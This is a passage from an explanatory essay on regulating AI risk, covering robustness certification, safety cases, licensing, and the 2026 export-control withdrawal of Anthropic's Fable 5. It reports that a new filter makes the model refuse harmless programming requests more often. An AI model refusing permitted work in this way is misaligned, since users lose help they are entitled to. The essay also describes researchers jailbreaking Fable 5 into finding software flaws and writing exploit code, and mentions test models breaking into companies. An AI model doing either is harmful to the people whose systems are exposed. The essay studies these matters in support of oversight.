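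The limit and the test also use different units: the limit is per hour, but the test measures errors per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if one missed image counted as a failure, the network could miss only about one in 100 trillion and still meet the limit. A real car would get another chance a fraction of a second later, so the regulator would have to specify how many misses in a row count as a failure.

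### Small networks, language models and attackers

Researchers have compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, which are small enough for both methods. The estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and on slightly larger networks it had not finished after a day.

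Whether this accuracy is enough for mission-critical systems, as Levy and Perl say it is, depends on how rare the failures are. In a separate check on text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that a model would withstand 94.44 per cent of the changes, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when about 5 per cent of cases fail, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. The published checks therefore support the method for fairly common failures but provide little evidence that it works for the very rare ones that an aviation-style limit concerns.

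The method has further problems with language models. When researchers varied sentences by changing single letters, the scores often failed the bell-curve check even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee does not hold unless they pass. Levy and Perl suggest choosing different variations. If the tester replaces words with others of similar meaning, the scores usually do follow a bell curve, but the certificate then doesn't cover typing errors, which customers also make. The other fallback, trying every possible variation, is impractical for large models. The method also assumes a fixed set of answers with a score for each, which a chatbot's free-form reply about paracetamol does not have.

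RoMA is not claimed to cover attackers, and random variations can easily miss the one unusual phrase that gets past a safeguard. A certificate also doesn't apply to inputs that vary by more than ε. Levy and Perl propose adding a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and brings the car to a safe stop. In the pharmacy example, the equivalent would be to pass the question to a pharmacist.

A regulator could use this approach now for a narrow system with a moderate limit, such as a scanner that may miss at most one tumour in a thousand under stated conditions. It offers no way to test whether a frontier model meets a limit on extinction risk.

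### An argument that a regulator can reject

When no single test is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the main claim might be that it gives dangerous advice at most once in ten million conversations. The developer could argue that the model alone does so once in 100,000 conversations and that a filter catches 99 per cent of those answers, leaving one in ten million. The evidence would be test results for the model and the filter.

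A regulator can challenge the multiplication in this argument, which works only if the filter catches the model's actual mistakes as well as it caught those in the test. A filter trained similarly to the model may not. The regulator could demand a new test or refuse the case. Lee and colleagues would have a government body or an accredited outsider check that each case is complete and its evidence authentic. They would also keep approved versions in a registry so that auditors can trace later changes.

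They also explain why such arguments are weaker for AI than for machines built to a specification. Developers often have no correct answer to measure against, so they argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The pharmacy might claim that its chatbot is as safe as its telephone advice line, but the comparison proves little if nobody measured how often the staff on that line were wrong.

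Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. But the method can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. An AI developer that has already announced a release date would be similarly tempted to assume that its system is safe.

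Licensing lets a regulator enforce its refusal, because a company cannot operate without a licence and can lose it later. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), Russell called that June for licensing with minimum standards that companies must meet before they build frontier systems and again before they release them. Standards that apply before building would also cover unreleased models, like those that broke into real companies during tests.

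Licensing works poorly against people who ignore it. According to Stellar Moments, Russell's answer is to build a check into computer chips so that they run only software that carries a proof of compliance. Chips are easier to control than software because few factories can make advanced ones, while anyone can copy software. The engineers he consulted were reasonably optimistic about the idea, but nobody can yet supply such a proof for general-purpose models.

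### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

American export controls took two leading models off the market in June 2026, without any licensing law. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. The order came three days later. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order to Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this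 kind.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models already on sale could do the same. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also leads the model to refuse harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

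Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look small. Even so, the government did not require perfection, since it let the model return with a safeguard that a known technique can defeat in up to 1 per cent of cases. But it published no risk limit that Fable 5 had exceeded on 12 June or met on 30 June. No statute required approval, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, an email security company. Paubox also quotes Christopher Padilla, who once ran export controls for the same department. He welcomed the result but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

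A published limit would also have protected the government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Outsiders had no standard for judging whether the order was a response to the flaw or to that dispute.

Anthropic says it is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Governments would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models could also leave open how much risk justifies blocking one.

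Other governments have used such powers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. China reviews public chatbots before launch, using the 90 per cent pass mark described earlier, and had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Governments can therefore run approval before release on a large scale, at least when the test is easy to pass.

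### Can anyone estimate the risk?

According to Russell, the companies object that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk. For catastrophes, they have a point. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes Russell on chief executives who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. These figures are opinions, because nobody has derived them from failure records, the way engineers derive failure rates for aircraft parts.

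One reply is that a rough estimate may be enough. If an estimate of one in a thousand per year is 10,000 times too high, the true risk is one in ten million, which is still ten times Russell's limit. This argument persuades only people who think the executives are roughly right about the risk. Someone who considers extinction by current models practically impossible will conclude that those models meet the limit.

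The bigger danger is that the developer supplies the risk estimate. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers said one in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so a regulator that accepted the managers' figure would have approved a craft roughly 1,500 times more dangerous than claimed.

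A developer can meet a strict limit without estimating the risk if its model is too weak to do the harm, as GPT-2 is too weak to cause human extinction. A limit on extinction risk would therefore allow weak models and block any model whose developer couldn't show that it was incapable of causing a catastrophe. Until someone finds a better way to measure the risk, this would amount to a moratorium on the most capable models. A legislature might want a moratorium, but it should understand that it is voting for one.

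### Who sets the limit, and who gains from it

Regulators may lack the staff to judge a safety case. The Commerce Department's testing centre assessed Anthropic's old and new safeguards within weeks in June, but the question was narrow and the company helped. For broader work, participants in the London meeting proposed that governments set the acceptable risk and license private certifiers to check compliance. Russell cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. American insurers created it when early electrical wiring was causing fires, and they wanted strict tests because they had to pay for the damage. A certifier that depends on fees from AI companies would have an incentive to be lenient, unless it could lose its licence for approving a dangerous model.

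Approval also costs money, which favours large companies. A $20 million safety case would take 0.04% of the income of a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but half that of a start-up with $40 million. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, urges governments to take Anthropic's warnings seriously without letting them become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories. Exempting models below a given level of capability would spare most start-ups this expense. A published limit may also be fairer to small companies than weeks of negotiation in Washington, as happened in June, because few of them could spare the staff.

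Developers now set the limits themselves, even under laws like California's. Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that Meta promises in its framework to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta itself judges what is acceptable. Singhal contrasts this with the international safety standard, which bases tolerable risk on society's current values. Under Levy and Perl's first stage, a public authority, not the developer, would choose δ.

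Singhal also objects that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it, so a model can stay within every boundary its developer set while the service built on it remains dangerous. A public limit does not remove this objection. It applies less to a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, because that danger is present wherever the model is used. It largely applies to advice about doses. A limit on the model's release would not show the pharmacy chain whether its customers mention their liver disease, so the chain would need its own limit and a test on the questions those customers actually ask.
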